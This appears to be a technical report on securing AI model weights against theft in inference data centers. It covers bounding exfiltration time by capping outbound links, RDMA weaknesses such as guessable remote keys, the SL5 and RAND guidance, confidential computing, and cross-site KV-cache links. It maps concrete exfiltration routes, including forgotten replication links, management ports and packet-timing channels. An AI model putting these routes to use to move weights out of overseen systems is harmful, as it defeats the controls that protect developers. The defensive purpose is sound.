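| Same zone, weights compressed to 144 GB | 1.4 days | Weakens |
| Same zone, but legitimate output requires a cap of 1 TB a day | 1 day | Weakens |
| Ten such zones joined by uncapped links | 1 day | Weakens |
| One forgotten 1 Gbps link out of the zone | 2.2 hours | Fails |
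| KV-cache link at 60 Gbps to a machine outside | 133 seconds | Fails |
| 10,000 hosts with separate caps of 100 GB a day | 86 seconds | Fails |
| Encrypted copy already stolen, key readable by the serving hosts | Time to send 256 bits | Fails |

An auditor can work out which row applies before examining any software, by listing every link that leaves the zone and adding up their limits. Choosing which machines belong in the zone is harder, because each machine left outside needs a capped link to the machines inside.

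## Drawing the boundary around the machines that hold weights

An auditor has to know which machines are in the weight-holding zone before adding up the links that leave it. They can work this out with a short procedure that uses a list of machines and a list of the links between them.

### The procedure

1. Mark every machine that holds weights.
2. Mark every machine to which a marked machine can send data over an uncapped link.
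3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more machines.
4. List the links that lead from marked machines to unmarked ones, and add up their limits.

The marked machines form the zone. Every link on the final list has a cap, because otherwise step 2 would have added the machine at its far end. No smaller zone works, since leaving out any machine that step 2 added would put an uncapped link across the boundary.

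Step 1 has to include copies that serve no users, such as backups, saved checkpoints and the weights on training machines, because a thief needs only one copy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of how well existing standards fit training clusters, describes a checkpoint as both a recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model. RAND (2024), in a study of weight security based on interviews with 32 experts, warns that extra, less secure copies can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

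In step 2, a limit counts as a cap only if the attacker can't reach the equipment that enforces it. A rate limit in a host's own software doesn't count, because an attacker who controls the host can remove it. A firewall rule that allows one kind of traffic at full speed doesn't count either.

Most cables carry data equally fast in both directions, so a link that the operator uses only to bring data in can also carry data out. A data diode is an exception because data can physically pass through it in only one direction. A diode that points into the zone adds no machines to the zone and no outbound capacity.

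Management ports are easy to miss. Most servers contain a small separate computer, called the baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart the server or replace its firmware remotely. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, notes that these controllers run independently of the server's operating system and have their own network. If 15 servers each have a 1 Gbps management port and an attacker can pass data from the servers to the controllers, the ports together can send out 1 TB in about 9 minutes.

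Sometimes the procedure reaches a machine with an uncapped internet connection. The zone then grows to include the internet, so there is no boundary. The operator has to cut or cap a link somewhere on the path to that machine and start again.

### The cut bound

The sum from step 4 goes into the earlier formula for the least time a theft can take. In symbols, if W is the size of the weights, T is the time and c₁ to cₙ are the limits on the n links that leave the zone:

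T ≥ W / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

In network-flow theory, a cut is a set of links whose removal would separate two parts of a network, and this inequality is a cut bound. It holds however the attacker splits or routes the data, because every path from the weights to the outside crosses the boundary at least once.

Under the max-flow min-cut theorem, the fastest possible flow between two points equals the total capacity of the smallest cut between them. If the building's only connection to the outside carries less than the zone's links combined, that connection determines the real minimum time. The auditor doesn't have to find the smallest cut, because any cut guarantees a minimum time.

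An attacker can shorten the theft by sending fewer bytes. If r is the size of the compressed weights as a fraction of the original, the bound becomes:

T ≥ r × W / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The compression that Brown and colleagues achieved on a small model would make r about 0.144 for a model stored at 8 bits per parameter. The value of r also depends on what the attacker already has. If the developer fine-tuned a public model, the attacker needs only the differences from that model, which may be much smaller than the full set of weights.

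Nobody knows the lowest possible r, so a designer has to choose a pessimistic value and lower it as compression methods improve.

The same formula gives the highest total cap that meets a target time:

total cap ≤ r × W / target time

For a 1 TB model with r = 0.144 and a target of 30 days, the total cap can be at most 4.8 GB a day. That is 2.4 billion uncompressed tokens, enough for one decode host from LMSYS's H100 deployment running at full speed, but not for two.

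The period over which the equipment counts data also matters. If a cap allows 100 GB per calendar day and resets at midnight, an attacker can send one day's allowance just before midnight and the next just after, and so get 1 TB out in just over 8 days instead of 10. A limit on the rate per second avoids this but leaves less room for busy hours.

### A zone of 15 machines

In this example, a service runs a 1 TB model on four prefill machines and eight decode machines. Two cache stores keep KV caches for reuse, and a weight loader holds the copy of the model from which the other machines start. All 15 machines are on one RDMA network with 400 Gbps adapters. A request router sends prompts in and receives answers through a single device that limits outbound data to 100 GB a day. Staff bring new versions of the model to the loader on encrypted drives, so the loader needs no link to the training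 machines.

| Round | Machines added | Machines in the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 prefill, 8 decode, 1 weight loader | 13 |
| 1 | 2 cache stores | 15 |
| 2 | None | 15 |

The cache stores hold no weights, but the prefill machines can write to them at full speed, so the auditor adds them to the zone in the first round. In the second round, the auditor finds only links back into the zone and the capped link to the router, so the router stays outside.

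With one exit capped at 100 GB a day, sending out the weights would again take at least 10 days, or 1.4 days if they were compressed. The operator could lower the cap to 40 GB, since eight decode machines as fast as LMSYS's would send about 31 GB of uncompressed text a day. This would raise the two times to 25 and 3.6 days. If the operator also compressed the answers as well as the best published results suggest is possible, a cap of 6 GB might be enough, and the compressed weights would then take at least 24 days.

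### A forgotten replication link

Now suppose the auditor traces the cables and finds a 100 Gbps link, missing from the network diagram, that copies KV caches from one of the stores to a second site. The full 1 TB of weights can cross it in 80 seconds, and the compressed 144 GB in 12. The link carries about 10,800 times as much as the capped connection to the router, so tightening that cap would no longer make a practical difference.

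When the auditor repeats the procedure, it adds the store at the second site and then every machine that this store can reach. If the second site is a copy of the first, with 15 machines and its own router capped at 100 GB a day, the operator has these choices:

| What the operator does | Total limit on links out of the zone | Least time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the second site outside | 100 Gbps, plus 100 GB a day | 80 seconds |
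| Brings the second site into the zone | 200 GB a day | 5 days |
| Brings it in and halves both caps | 100 GB a day | 10 days |
| Caps the replication link at 10 GB a day | 110 GB a day | 9 days |
| Cuts the replication link | 100 GB a day | 10 days |

Bringing the second site into the zone doubles the number of machines to protect and adds a long cable between the sites. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept traffic on connections between data centers. The arrangement also works only if every exit at the second site has a cap.

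A cap of 10 GB a day keeps the zone small but makes replication almost useless, because only one 6.2 GB cache from the earlier Qwen3-235B example could cross each day.

Cutting the link is usually the best choice, because the second site can recompute any cache it lacks. The main drawback is that first answers are slower when users move between sites. An operator that runs prefill at one site and decode at the other can't cut the link so easily.

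If a data diode limited the link to carrying caches from the second site to the first, the first site's zone could stay at 15 machines. But the second site's zone would have to include both sites, because its weights could leave through the first site.

### From one accelerator to a whole building

The procedure finds the boundary of an existing system. An operator planning a new system can choose the boundary first, then design the system so that no fast link has to cross it.

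| Boundary | What it admits | Main cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | One chip and its memory | A tight cap works only if one chip can run the whole model | Weights sent out as expert traffic or KV cache, if the model needs several chips |
| Host | 4 to 8 accelerators, with the host's processors and operating system | No separate prefill machines or shared cache store | Many small zones, probably with the same software flaws |
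| Rack | Up to 72 GPUs in 18 hosts, on NVIDIA's NVL72 systems | No sharing of KV caches between racks | RDMA adapters that still connect the rack to others |
| RDMA network | Every prefill machine, decode machine and store on the network | A large zone that needs a high cap | Ordinary Ethernet, management ports and CXL cables |
| Building | Every machine on the site, including office and cooling systems | All outbound traffic shares one limit | Drives and devices that people carry out |

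**Accelerator.** Few large models fit on one chip, and chips that share a model must exchange data far too quickly for a bandwidth cap to work. At the NVLink speed of a GB300 system, a GPU holding 217 GB of weights could send them to its neighbors in about 0.24 seconds. VentureBeat lists twice the bandwidth for NVIDIA's newer Rubin system, which would cut the time to 0.12 seconds. Protection at this level has to come from encryption and memory isolation in the chip.

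**Host.** If the whole model fits on one host, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, an operator can give each host its own cap. Judging by Fu and colleagues' measurements, staying on one host would reduce throughput by roughly 18 to 53% compared with a larger arrangement in the same rack.

An operator can draw the boundary around an NVL72 rack, which has enough NVLink capacity to keep prefill, decode and expert traffic inside. This works only if the operator disconnects the rack's RDMA adapters or puts them behind the cap. With one 400 Gbps adapter per GPU, the 72 adapters could move 1 TB out of the rack in 0.3 seconds.

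A single rack could generate about 83 GB of uncompressed text a day if half its GPUs each ran decode at the 13,386 tokens per second that LMSYS measured on a GB200 system. In eight days, that output would equal the size of DeepSeek-V3's weights, which is 671 GB. As accelerators get faster, a zone of a given size needs a higher cap, unless the models also grow or the operator compresses the answers.

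The **RDMA network** is the natural boundary for a service that spans several racks, because KV caches and expert traffic can move freely inside it. But an operator may have attached other machines to it, such as those used for training. Guo and Tomlinson also describe data centers where several customers share the network. An operator may therefore need a separate network for each zone.

An auditor can check a boundary drawn around the whole building by finding every cable that leaves the site, without knowing how the serving software works. However, an attacker can collect the weights on any machine in the building, including one that an outside contractor maintains. A fast link between buildings also merges their zones. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which joins data centers with dedicated fiber to train a single model across them.

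Dividing a service into smaller zones helps only if an attacker who gets into one can't get into the others, and a shared management network makes it more likely that they can. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of the management systems can spread across a whole cluster.

The best boundary is usually a single rack if the service fits in one, or otherwise a dedicated RDMA network inside one building. A second bandwidth cap where cables leave the building would catch some mistakes in the inner boundary. It could allow much more traffic than the inner cap and still far less than a forgotten 100 Gbps link could carry.

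### The SL5 draft's network rules

The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed published attempt to write rules for this kind of boundary. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft supplements NIST's general catalog of security controls and focuses on measures that take years to prepare.

An outer boundary surrounds the SL5 Network, which has no connection to outside networks and can span several sites. Inside it, a second boundary surrounds the Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected models. A company that serves customers over the internet can't adopt the outer boundary as written, but it can apply the enclave rules.

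Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals need direct access to the weights, so they take place in an enclave. Programmers can't write and run code interactively there. Research experiments designed by an AI model run outside the enclave on confined machines.

The draft's rules don't make clear where a KV-cache store should go. A cache store doesn't need direct access to the weights, and the draft says such systems should operate outside the enclave. But it also advises moving high-volume systems inside, and a cache store fits that description too. The boundary procedure resolves the conflict by putting a store inside the enclave if its link from the serving machines is uncapped.

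Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to live with a low hardware limit on outbound data:

- The enclave can delete a model's hidden reasoning before sending the answer. If a model writes 4,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, this removes 90% of the output.
- It can combine many results into one, or extract only the information that the recipient needs.
- The protected model can write a high-level plan for an experiment, and a less capable model outside can work out the details.

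The draft doesn't name the alternative controls that it requires where the narrow-output premise fails.

The single-facility rule and the ban on network links between enclaves would together prohibit the replication link in the 15-machine example. If the second site were a separate enclave, the link would connect two enclaves directly. If the operator treated both sites as one enclave, that enclave would span two facilities. The cut bound alone is less strict, since it allows a zone of any extent as long as the total limit is low enough.

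The draft requires encrypted drives for larger transfers. These are practical for moving a new version of a model, but not for a KV cache that a user is waiting for. Relying on them would also make training across several sites difficult. Thiergart and colleagues suggest one speculative workaround, in which the sites exchange training updates by courier once a day.

Several questions that matter for the boundary remain open:

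- **The outbound limit.** An operator can fill this gap with the cut bound, after choosing a target time and a value for r.
- **The size of an enclave.** The draft doesn't settle whether enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings. It does call for shielded racks, but to block electromagnetic leaks.
- **Links between sites.** It is unclear whether encryption can protect long-distance connections against the most capable states, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series.

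The SL5 Task Force (2026), the nonprofit that publishes the draft, updated it on June 4, 2026, but kept the version number 0.1. The network rules in its *Security Architecture Overview* are the same as in March, and its *Open Questions* still lists all three questions.

### RAND's guidance

The term SL5 comes from the 2024 RAND study, which defined five security levels for model weights. Its requirements for the boundary become stricter at each level:

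| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that affect the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Less capable than organized cybercriminals | Keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Use dedicated devices for weights, and interfaces that make copying harder |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolate weight storage, and limit its output rate in hardware |
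| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

RAND lists the SL4 output limit under weight storage. Serving machines also hold the weights in memory, so a limit on the storage system alone would not cover the serving machines' connections. An auditor should apply the limit to both.

The exception for production use at SL5 is large, because most companies need these links to serve customers. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and called for more research on how to serve models at that level.

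Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought output limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Either view could be right, depending on whether the limit applies to a whole zone or to each serving machine.

By August 2026, RAND was more optimistic about special-purpose sites. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run trained models, with strict partitions and one-way data diodes, and concludes that operators can build them with proven technology. Because the sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Operators of a commercial service that updates its software every few weeks would find these conditions hard to accept.

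RAND's advice for ordinary AI systems relies on segmentation, which divides a network into parts and controls which machines can communicate between them. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends segmenting networks to isolate sensitive infrastructure. Related controls call for isolating weight storage from external access and protecting APIs with firewalls and gateways.

Segmentation makes it harder for an attacker to reach the weights, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum time for theft. A rule that lets a prefill machine write to a cache store still allows it to write at 400 Gbps. To use the cut bound, an auditor needs a rate limit for every permitted connection that leaves the zone.

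Dividing the network by machine function can also put the boundary in the wrong place. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into computing, storage, access and management zones. In the 15-machine example, the prefill and decode machines would be in the computing zone, the cache stores and weight loader in the storage zone, and the router in the access zone. A cap on traffic between computing and storage would block the KV caches, so the cap has to surround both zones and leave the router outside. Guo and Tomlinson mention rate limits for high-security sites, but they place them at the gateways to the outside.

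Like encryption keys, the ideas behind a model's algorithms take up too little data for a cap to protect them. RAND warned in July 2026 that these ideas can leak through conversations or a visible screen. Under a cap of 100 GB a day, an attacker could send a text file describing them in less than a second.

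## Enforcing the boundary on an RDMA network

A boundary protects the weights only if the network enforces it. On an ordinary network, an administrator would put firewall rules on every host and check the logs afterwards. But most data on an RDMA network bypasses the software that applies those rules and writes those logs.

### Why host firewalls and logs miss the traffic

A host firewall is part of the operating system. When an ordinary packet arrives, the network adapter hands it to the operating system, which checks it against the firewall's rules, can write a log entry, and passes the data to a program. RDMA skips these steps. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out that bypassing the operating system also bypasses all its security features and access controls.

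RDMA transfers can be two-sided or one-sided. In a two-sided transfer, a program on the receiving machine prepares a buffer and finds out when the data arrives. In a one-sided transfer, a remote machine specifies a memory address on the host, and the host's adapter reads or writes there without notifying the processor. vLLM's cache reads, Mooncake Store's writes and fabric-lib's weight updates are one-sided.

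Theft over RDMA is hard to investigate. Copying data out of a machine normally leaves traces in its logs, but a remote machine can read the memory of a compromised RDMA host without leaving any, as Xing, Hsu and colleagues explain in *Bedrock*, their 2022 paper on a system for securing RDMA.

One-sided reads also complicate firewall rules on the network itself. A read from outside the zone begins with a small incoming request, and the data leaves in the reply. A rule that blocks connections opened from inside the zone but allows those opened from outside would let the weights out.

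### Memory registration and remote keys

Before a remote machine can use part of a host's memory, software on the host has to register that region with the adapter. The adapter creates a number called the remote key, and the host gives it to the machines that may use the region, along with the region's address and a connection number. Each one-sided request carries all three, and the adapter makes three checks:

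1. The connection number exists.
2. The remote key belongs to a registered region.
3. The requested address is inside that region.

If a check fails, the adapter drops the request without notifying the application. Otherwise, it copies the data.

The checks are a weak defense because the keys are easy to guess. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) examined the keys for the first 5,000 regions registered on one host and concluded that they were not secret. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that attackers could impersonate other machines and access memory without permission. In a talk on a proposed fix called sRDMA, Taranov (2021) counted ten vulnerabilities and eight possible mitigations.

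Many applications also leave RDMA's optional protections unused. A program can sort its connections into protection domains with different access rights, but Rothenberger's team found that many open-source systems put every connection in one domain. Xing and colleagues found that none of the 13 systems they checked used memory windows, which can restrict access to a single connection.

A later paper, *NeVerMore* (2022), reports other weaknesses, in the RDMA connection manager (the software that sets up connections) and in storage systems that give hosts access to remote SSDs over RDMA. An operator who keeps KV caches on such storage has to consider both.

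An attacker who controls a serving host doesn't need to guess its keys, because they can register any memory there and hand out the keys. Guessable keys matter more when the attacker starts on a machine without weights and wants to reach one that has them. An operator can limit what a guessed key exposes by registering only KV-cache memory on production hosts and turning off features such as SGLang's R-Fork, which also registers the weights. This helps only while the serving host is uncompromised.

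### Network controls, from strongest to weakest

| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate physical network | All RDMA traffic to the outside | Other adapters and management ports on the same hosts |
| Partitions enforced by switches | Traffic to machines that are not on the list | The amount of data sent to permitted machines |
| Rules on smart network adapters | Forbidden traffic from one host or virtual machine | Other adapters in the host, and attackers who can reprogram the smart one |
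| Link encryption | Wiretaps and forged packets | Anything a compromised host sends |

#### A separate physical network

The operator can build the zone's RDMA network from dedicated switches and cables, with no connection to anything else. Even an attacker with full control of every host then can't send data out of the zone over this network, because no cable leads out. This design also meets the isolation rule in vLLM's *Security*.

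But the hosts usually have other connections. In the 15-machine example, the decode machines also send answers to the router, and every server may have a management port. An attacker who controls a host on two networks can copy data between them, so the other connections still need a cap.

The type of network affects how easily someone can undo the separation by mistake. InfiniBand uses its own equipment and needs a gateway to reach an Ethernet network. Large cloud data centers mostly use RoCEv2, which puts RDMA requests inside ordinary internet packets. Any standard router can forward these packets, so one cable from a RoCE switch to the company network may create an uncapped exit.

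#### Partitions enforced by switches

Several services often share one set of switches, and the operator can use partitions to keep their traffic apart. On InfiniBand, every packet between programs carries a 16-bit partition key, and a central program called the subnet manager assigns each port a list of keys to accept. The InfiniBand specification requires adapters to reject packets whose key isn't on the list, but makes this check optional for switches. The operator should turn on the check in the switches too, because an attacker may be able to tamper with the adapter of a compromised host.

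Whoever controls the subnet manager can change the partitions, so it shouldn't run on a serving host. If OpenSM, a widely used open-source subnet manager, can't find its partition file, it gives every port full membership in a default partition. Losing that file could therefore merge two zones without interrupting service in either.

On Ethernet, the operator writes access lists for the switches. The safest list names the permitted connections and blocks everything else. A list that blocks only known file-transfer and web ports would miss RoCE, which uses UDP instead. The list also shouldn't rely on the source address alone, because an attacker with administrator rights on a host can forge that address.

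Bedrock shows that a switch can also compare each packet's source address with the physical port it arrived on, which exposes forged addresses from other machines. The switch can restrict a client to certain memory ranges and operations. It can also log RDMA requests to a separate server, which creates the record that the hosts can't provide. Logging only the requests takes far less bandwidth than copying all the data.

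Bedrock is less useful against an attacker who has taken over a host completely. It relies on software in the host's operating system to distinguish programs on the same machine, and the attacker could disable that software. The logs may reveal a theft, but perhaps only after a fast link has carried the whole model. Bedrock also needs programmable switches, and Intel stopped developing its Tofino chips for such switches in 2023.

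Partitions and access lists don't usually limit how much data permitted machines can send, so a link to a machine outside the zone also needs a rate limit on its switch port.

#### Rules on smart network adapters

A smart network adapter has its own processors and can apply rules before a packet leaves the host. It can distinguish between virtual machines that share one cable, which a switch may not be able to do.

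But the adapter is inside a machine that the attacker may control, so its rules are effective only if the host can't change the adapter's settings or firmware. NVIDIA's BlueField adapters, for example, have a mode that denies the host access to their settings. An attacker could still bypass the rules through an ordinary adapter in the same host, so every adapter has to enforce them.

Smart adapters can also cost more than switches for the same capacity. When Xing and colleagues compared one vendor's list prices, a programmable adapter cost $13.80 per Gbps and a programmable switch cost $2.70.

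#### Link encryption

RDMA packets, including the remote keys they carry, normally travel unencrypted. TLS, which encrypts web traffic, doesn't work here because software would have to process the data first. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes encrypting the data in the adapter's hardware instead. Google's PSP protocol does this without using the host's processor.

Encryption stops someone who taps a cable from reading the weights or copying a remote key, but the adapter also encrypts whatever a compromised host gives it. If a machine outside the zone has the right decryption key, it can decrypt stolen weights as easily as it can decrypt a legitimate KV cache.

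Encryption can also interfere with inspection. A switch running Bedrock can't check memory addresses inside encrypted requests, although it can still count bytes and limit their rate. An operator should therefore use encryption to supplement a physical boundary, most importantly on links between sites.

### Making the accelerator its own protected domain

Every network control is designed to keep the weights from leaving, on the assumption that the host can read them. Accelerators could make these controls less important by hiding the weights from the host.

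In the accelerators that the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for, not even an administrator on the host could override the memory protection. Data would pass through the accelerator in this order:

1. Encrypted data arrives from its origin.
2. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to the memory it is about to use.
3. It decrypts the data and computes the result.
4. It encrypts the result and only then restores the host's access.

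The draft also calls for a secure component that prevents the host from accessing the keys. The accelerator would reject firmware not signed by the manufacturer.

To stop an attacker from combining approved operations to get data out, the draft suggests either having the firmware enforce an approved sequence or merging operations into larger programs that the developer has checked for leaks. It lists as an open question whether either approach is feasible for real workloads.

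#### What NVIDIA's hardware provides

NVIDIA sells a partial version of this separation under the name confidential computing. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes it for those two generations, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* covers the newer Rubin generation. VentureBeat reports that the Rubin rack encrypts every internal bus.

| Generation | Largest protected domain | NVLink traffic | Processors it relies on |
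|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 GPUs | Unencrypted | Intel or AMD |
| Blackwell | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Intel or AMD |
| Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Encrypted | NVIDIA's Vera |

On Hopper and Blackwell, the serving software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's operating system can't read. Before the virtual machine receives any secrets, it must pass a remote check called attestation. Each GPU contains a private key from the factory and uses it to sign a report on its hardware. A verification service compares that report and similar measurements from the processor with known-good values. If they match, the developer can then release the key that decrypts the weights. Data moving between the processor and the GPU is also encrypted, so the host has access only to ciphertext.

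Confidential mode also restricts the baseboard management controller, the small computer behind a server's management port. The controller can read basic information about a GPU's health but not the data in the GPU's memory.

The slowdown is small. In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a Blackwell system running Qwen3.5-397B lost between 1.0% and 7.5% of its throughput, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA didn't test a system that sends KV caches between servers.

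#### What is missing

Confidential computing was designed to protect a customer from the owner of the machine. [comment removed]

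## Handling KV-cache transfer between data centers or operators

An operator that runs prefill at one site and decode at another needs a fast link between them, so it can't remove that link by isolating each site's RDMA network. The safety of the weights then depends on what is at the other end of the link and how much of the traffic the operator can account for.

### Why operators want to separate the sites

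Prefill needs fast arithmetic and decode needs fast memory, so hardware that suits one phase is often poor value for the other. Chipmakers have begun to specialize their chips by phase. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA GTC 2026*, NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory and reads it at 22 TB per second. The Groq 3 LPU, which NVIDIA is adding for decode, has only 500 MB but reads it at 150 TB per second.

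An operator may not have both kinds of chip in one building. *Prefill-as-a-Service* explains that companies usually pool accelerators by type and location, and that connecting different types of machines at RDMA speed takes custom engineering. Specialized chips also can't switch roles, so some machines in a cluster with a fixed mix sit idle whenever the balance between long prompts and long answers shifts. A link to another site lets the operator add prefill capacity wherever the right chips are.

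Operators can get part of the gain from separating prefill and decode without a second site. vLLM's *Next-Level Inference* reports 2.5 times the goodput after splitting the eight AMD GPUs of a single host between the two phases.

### Moonshot's case study

Moonshot's researchers connected two clusters over a cloud network of about 100 Gbps. One had 32 H200 GPUs and did only prefill. The other had 64 H20 GPUs, which are slower at arithmetic, and did both prefill and decode. They ran the trillion-parameter hybrid model whose cache grows by only about 17 KB per token.

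A request goes through these steps:

1. A scheduler counts the prompt tokens for which no stored cache exists.
2. If there are more than 19,400, the scheduler sends the request to the H200 cluster. Otherwise the H20 cluster handles it alone.
3. The H200 cluster runs prefill and sends each layer's cache over ordinary TCP connections while it computes the next.
4. The H20 cluster generates the answer.

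Only prompts above a length threshold go to the H200 cluster. Prefill time grows faster than cache size as prompts get longer, so long prompts save the most computation for each byte sent. About half of the requests went to the cluster, with an average of 44,000 new tokens each.

| Arrangement | Requests per second | Average time to first token | Slowest 10% wait at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 H20 GPUs | 2.11 | 4.4 s | 9.7 s |
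| H200s do all prefill, H20s do all decode | 2.45 | 1.7 s | 3.5 s |
| H200s do long prefills, H20s do the rest | 3.24 | 2.2 s | 3.5 s |

The selective arrangement has 54% more throughput than the uniform cluster, and its link carries an average of 13 Gbps. But H200s cost more than H20s, so the gain at equal cost is about 15%.

These figures come from a model of the system. The researchers measured prefill times and cache sizes, then put them into formulas that assume evenly spaced requests and treat every long prompt as having the average length. Real traffic comes in bursts, which could lower the gain or require a faster link.

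The comparison also omits the option of having the H200 cluster handle long requests from start to finish, including decode. This option matters for security because no KV cache would have to leave the cluster. It would probably be less efficient, but the case study doesn't show by how much.

### Where Cerebras, AWS and NVIDIA put the machines

Cerebras makes accelerators from whole silicon wafers, with tens of gigabytes of very fast memory on each. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a production system in which AMD GPUs run prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 machines run decode. The system delivered five times the throughput per megawatt of CS-3 machines alone, at the same generation speed.

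AWS had announced a similar service with Cerebras eight months earlier. Amazon (2026) describes AWS's Trainium chips running prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 machines running decode, connected by Amazon's own fast network adapters. In December, NVIDIA announced a third combination, with its GB300 racks running prefill.

| System | Prefill | Decode | Location | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras cloud | AMD GPUs | CS-3 | Probably one site | In production since November 2026 |
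| AWS and Cerebras | Trainium | CS-3 | AWS data centers | Announced in March 2026 |
| NVIDIA and Cerebras | GB300 NVL72 | CS-3 | One interconnected cluster | First customer deployments under way |

Talpade doesn't say where Cerebras's AMD GPUs are. The GPUs exchange caches with the CS-3 machines over RDMA, which suggests a short distance. The design that Cerebras offers its partners puts both kinds of machine on one network at one site. Talpade lists AWS as an early-access partner, so it's unclear whether the AWS service has launched.

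Operators can therefore combine different vendors' chips without sending KV caches between buildings. If prefill and decode share a site, one output cap can cover both. Of these systems, only Moonshot's needs a link that leaves the site.

The performance figures also involve little risk of theft, because Cerebras measured its fivefold gain on GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are public. The AWS service will offer both open-weight models and Amazon's own Nova models, whose weights Amazon has reason to protect. Amazon promises the same isolation between customers as on the rest of AWS, but its announcement doesn't mention any limit on traffic between the Trainium and CS-3 machines.

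### What the link carries in a day

An average of 13 Gbps adds up quickly:

13 gigabits per second × 86,400 seconds / 8 ≈ 140,000 GB a day

That is 140 TB, or 140 copies of the 1 TB example model. An attacker could send one copy in about 10 minutes at the link's average rate, or in 80 seconds at the full 100 Gbps. Even an attacker who kept the transfer to 1% of normal traffic would need only 17 hours.

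No volume cap can both permit this service and protect the weights. The link carries about 139,000 caches a day, averaging 0.95 GB each, and the earlier cap of 100 GB a day would allow only 105 of them.

By comparison, the whole system sends its users only about 0.57 GB of text a day, at 3.24 requests per second and 1,024 tokens per answer. If the total data leaving the two clusters were capped at 1 GB a day, stealing the 1 TB model would take 1,000 days, or 144 days if the weights were compressed. The narrow-output premise therefore holds well for the two clusters together, but it fails for the prefill cluster alone because that cluster has to send out the much larger KV cache.

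The prefill and decode clusters both hold the model weights. A CS-3 gets its speed from storing all the weights on the chip (Cerebras, 2026), so a decode site with these machines is as much a target as the prefill site.

The decode site already holds the weights, so an attacker at the prefill site gains nothing by merely copying them there. The link becomes dangerous when data can leave the decode site faster than it can leave the prefill site. The link also exposes anything that only the prefill site holds, such as a newer model or a training checkpoint. Before the sites are connected, an auditor should compare how fast data can leave each one and which models each holds.

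### Keeping both phases in one building

The simplest response is to avoid the link by putting both kinds of chip in one building, as in the NVIDIA and Cerebras design. KV caches can then move freely behind a single cap.

If the chips are already in different buildings, each site can run both prefill and decode for the requests it receives. The router sends prompts to either site, and no cache leaves the site that produced it. The operator loses some of the benefit of specialized hardware, but an attacker who breaks into one site has no direct path to the other.

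The main drawback is lost efficiency, about 15% for equal spending in Moonshot's model. The loss could be larger for an operator with many idle prefill chips at a distant site, or much smaller if the distant chips decode reasonably well.

### Treating both sites as one zone

An operator that needs the link can include both sites in the weight-holding zone. The output cap then applies to everything that leaves the zone.

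In Moonshot's arrangement, the prefill cluster never sends answers to users, so the only outbound connection it needs is its link to the decode cluster. The decode cluster can keep the only other exit. Adding the prefill site need not raise the total cap if the operator closes or caps the prefill site's management ports, backups and other exits.

The long cable still needs protection. As with a cache store outside the zone, the operator should put a separate encryption device at each end, with keys that the serving hosts can't read. If a compromised host tries to send weights to a third party along the same route, the third party receives only ciphertext.

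Someone tapping the cable could still learn something from the size and timing of packets, and a compromised host could deliberately vary both to send a message. Sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate would remove most of that channel, but it would also keep the link running at its peak rate all day.

Thiergart and colleagues require traffic leaving a Weight Enclave to run through hardened conduit with alarms, even when it is encrypted. That is feasible between neighboring buildings but hard to imagine over hundreds of kilometers. Their draft also leaves open how to provide spare encryption devices that block traffic when they fail, rather than letting it through unencrypted.

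A zone is harder to defend when it spans two companies, as when a developer runs prefill itself and rents decode capacity from a provider. Cerebras sells software for a similar division, in which a partner supplies the prefill system and Cerebras the decode system. The provider's machines hold the developer's weights, and the provider's staff control the exits. The developer therefore needs the right to inspect those exits, and needs the cap enforced by equipment that the provider can't reconfigure alone. If the provider refuses these terms, encrypting the link makes little difference, because the decode machines have to decrypt the cache.

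### Shrinking the cache

A smaller KV cache can be sent over a slower link, which gives an attacker less capacity for stealing weights. Hybrid attention reduces cache size the most. At 32,000 tokens, a server running Moonshot's hybrid model produces cache at 3.2 Gbps, about a tenth of the rate for Qwen3-235B, but this still adds up to 34 TB a day.

Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. *SMARTGEN* (Luo, Shen et al., 2026) mentions a method called HACK that uses 2 bits instead of 16. If Moonshot's entire cache could shrink eightfold, the link would carry about 17.5 TB a day. An attacker using all of that volume would need 82 minutes to send 1 TB, instead of 10 minutes.

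SmartGen itself uses selective transfer, based on the observation that a model pays attention to only some of the earlier tokens at each step:

1. The operator runs sample prompts in advance to find which positions in the cache usually matter.
2. During prefill, the server sends the entries at those positions first.
3. During decode, the other server requests any missing entries it needs.
4. Whenever the network is idle, the prefill server sends the rest.

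On rented GPUs with a 25 Gbps connection, this cut the delay before the second token by up to 4.3 times. The whole cache still crosses the link, however, because of the last step. For selective transfer to reduce the total volume, an operator would have to drop that step and accept a possible loss of accuracy or longer waits for missing entries.

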